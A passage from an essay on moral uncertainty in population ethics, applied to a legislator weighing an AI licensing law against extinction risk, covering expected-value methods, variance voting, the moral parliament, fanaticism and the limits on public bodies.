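This is positive if there are at least ten later generations. In that case the calculation favors the law, even though she thinks presentism is nine times as likely to be true. If humanity could last a billion years, with ten billion people in each century, a credence of one in ten million in the total view would be enough to favor the law.

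Greaves and Ord give a similar example, in which seven billion people are born each century for a million years. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000 by giving up 0.1% of its lifetime welfare. On the total view, the expected gain equals a tenth of a generation's welfare, or a hundred times the sacrifice. After subtracting the sacrifice, the total view favours the measure by 99 times as much as a person-affecting view opposes it. So the measure has the higher expected moral value if credence in the total view is more than about 1% of credence in the person-affecting view. Their figures for settling other planets give a ratio of 100 million.

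The total view does not always determine the result. If the legislator also has some credence in critical-level views, the method combines them with the total view into a single critical-level view. For example, 10% credence in the total view and 10% in a critical level of 70 have the same effect as 20% credence in a critical level of 35. She should then still want humanity to survive if later lives have an average welfare of 60, but if the average is 30, the large number of future lives counts against survival, even though those lives are good.

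### Giving each view an equal say

The result depends on how we compare the views, and not all views share an obvious unit. Greaves and Ord compare four people at welfare level 50 with sixteen people at level 25. The second group has the higher total, 400 instead of 200, and the first has the higher average, 50 instead of 25. Someone who gives the total and average views equal credence and simply adds these figures will choose the second group, because its lead of 200 in total welfare is larger than the first group's lead of 25 in average welfare. But nothing in the average view fixes the size of its unit. If we multiply its figures by a million, it still ranks populations the same way, but she will choose the first group.

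One solution is to rescale each view's values so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same for every view. If the only options are to pass the licensing law or reject it, the same amount is then at stake on each view, so the view with 90% credence always wins, however many future people there are. A related method, *variance voting*, equalises how widely each view's values are spread instead of the gap between the extremes. *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord 2020) devotes a chapter to it.

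These methods have their own problem, because an irrelevant option can change the result. Suppose someone adds a third bill that would certainly kill everyone at once. Nobody will vote for it, but it is now the worst option on both views. On the total view, with many later generations, the difference in value between passing and rejecting the law is about 32% of the distance from best to worst. On the presentist view it is about 2%, since 26 years is a small part of an expected life of 1,120 years. Multiplying these differences by the legislator's credences gives 3.2% for the law and 2.1% against it. Under these methods she should now pass the law, although she has learned nothing new about it from the third bill.

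### The moral parliament

Another approach replaces the calculation with bargaining. In a *moral parliament*, we imagine that each view has delegates in proportion to our credence in it, who negotiate and vote on what to do. In our example, the total view would have ten of the hundred seats and presentism would have ninety.

The delegates for the total view care far more about extinction than about most other things, so they would trade their votes on pensions, roads and schools for a safer AI policy. Presentists would readily agree to research that lowers the risk without delaying AI, because it also benefits people alive now. They would resist a five-year delay but might accept two years, which in Bostrom's model is much less bad for people now alive and still lowers extinction risk to about 16%. Each side would get much of what it cares about most, and the total view would not gain seats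 if there were more future people.

Bostrom defended his 2026 paper by saying that the person-affecting stance might be "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'", and that it is useful to work out what each component implies before combining them. If so, the launch dates in that paper reflect only the person-affecting view, and a policy that also took other views into account might be quite different.

The idea needs rules that nobody has agreed on. If the delegates decide each question by simple majority, the presentists win every time and have no reason to bargain. The outcome also depends on what else is on the agenda. If the licensing law is the only item, the total view's delegates have nothing to trade. The delegates would also have to know how to bargain over tiny risks of enormous losses, which is part of what we were unsure about.

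### Whether domination is fanatical

Critics call a method *fanatical* if it can make someone act on a view she thinks very unlikely merely because the stakes are very high according to that view. *Moral Uncertainty and the Problem of Fanaticism* (2023) illustrates this with a rescue robot that can enter only one of two rooms. In expectation, it would save two people in the left-hand room and one in the right-hand room. The robot has very little credence in a duty-based theory on which it should enter the right-hand room, but the choice matters so much according to that theory that the robot enters that room and saves fewer people.

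The example also shows that the total view is not the only view on which the stakes can be very large. Greaves and Ord point out that a rival view can keep outweighing the total view as the future population grows only if the stakes on the rival view also grow without limit, and they doubt that any plausible view meets this condition. But a strict version of the procreation asymmetry does, because it counts every miserable life and gives no weight to happy ones. The measure that lowers extinction risk by eight points and leaves 1% of people miserable adds 8 million expected miserable lives to each later generation. If each is at −80 and the average life is at 80, the measure does about 100 times as much good on the total view as it does harm on the strict asymmetry. The ratio stays the same however long humanity lasts. A legislator with 10% credence in the total view and 90% in the strict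 asymmetry should still support the measure, but one whose credence in the total view is below 1% should not.

Greaves and Ord accept that some results of this kind are absurd. A minuscule credence that it is good to set cats on fire for fun should not make anybody do it. They also discuss an unarmed mugger who promises to use secret powers to give you any finite reward you like if you hand over your wallet. However unlikely his story is, he can promise enough to make the expected value of handing it over positive, but doing so would still be foolish.

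However, they think that reducing the risk of extinction is more like buying insurance on a house. The chance of a fire is well below 1%, but we don't call the buyer a fanatic. They suggest that a reasonable person should have a credence of at least about 1% in the total view, since every alternative also has serious problems. The advice isn't repugnant either, because most people already think that human extinction would be very bad.

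This is persuasive for the 10% legislator, for whom ten later generations are enough reason to support the law. It is much less persuasive when a conclusion depends on a billion years of human history and a credence of one in ten million. The method also leads to a version of the repugnant conclusion. However little credence someone has in the total view, the method can require her to prefer a large enough population whose lives are barely worth living, or barely above her combined critical level. Greaves and Ord think this, like the mugger case, could justify changing the method for extreme cases. They also say that rejecting the method altogether is not unreasonable, but that anyone who does so must offer another way to choose.

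### What a public body may weigh

A legislature has no credences of its own, but Greaves and Ord suggest that their method could also apply to a group whose members disagree, with each view weighted by its support in the group. But then, if a tenth of citizens accept the total view, they could decide every question about extinction, because the stakes are highest on their view. Citizens could also gain influence by exaggerating the stakes on their views. Ordinary voting does not reward exaggeration, and negotiation between parties lets a minority win on the issues it cares about most. Democracies therefore have good reason to prefer something like the moral parliament to a calculation of expected moral value.

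They also have reason not to write a single theory of population into law. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (2019) argues that it would be irresponsible to build one into the objectives of an AI system, given how uncertain the theories are and how little political consensus there is. The same reasoning seems to apply to a government that sets its whole budget by the total view. But it applies equally to a finance ministry whose rules give later people no weight, since those rules would be justified only if every view on which those people count were false.

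So a legislature may give some weight to later people even if most of its members doubt that those people count, particularly when doing so burdens the living only slightly. Showing that a legislature must do this is harder. If Mogensen is right, people have no obligation to create more happy lives, even if they are certain that those lives would make the future better. A legislator who gives some credence to his view and some to stricter ones has a reason not to ignore the future, but the strength of that reason depends on how the views should be weighed against each other, which philosophers still dispute.

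Officials who carry out the law have less freedom. If the legislature has told a regulator to count benefits to citizens now alive, she can't give the total view 10% credence and add 10% of the enormous value it assigns to future lives to her cost-benefit analysis. She can report how the licensing law does under each view, including how many later generations must be counted before the result changes, and leave the weighing to politicians whom voters can remove.
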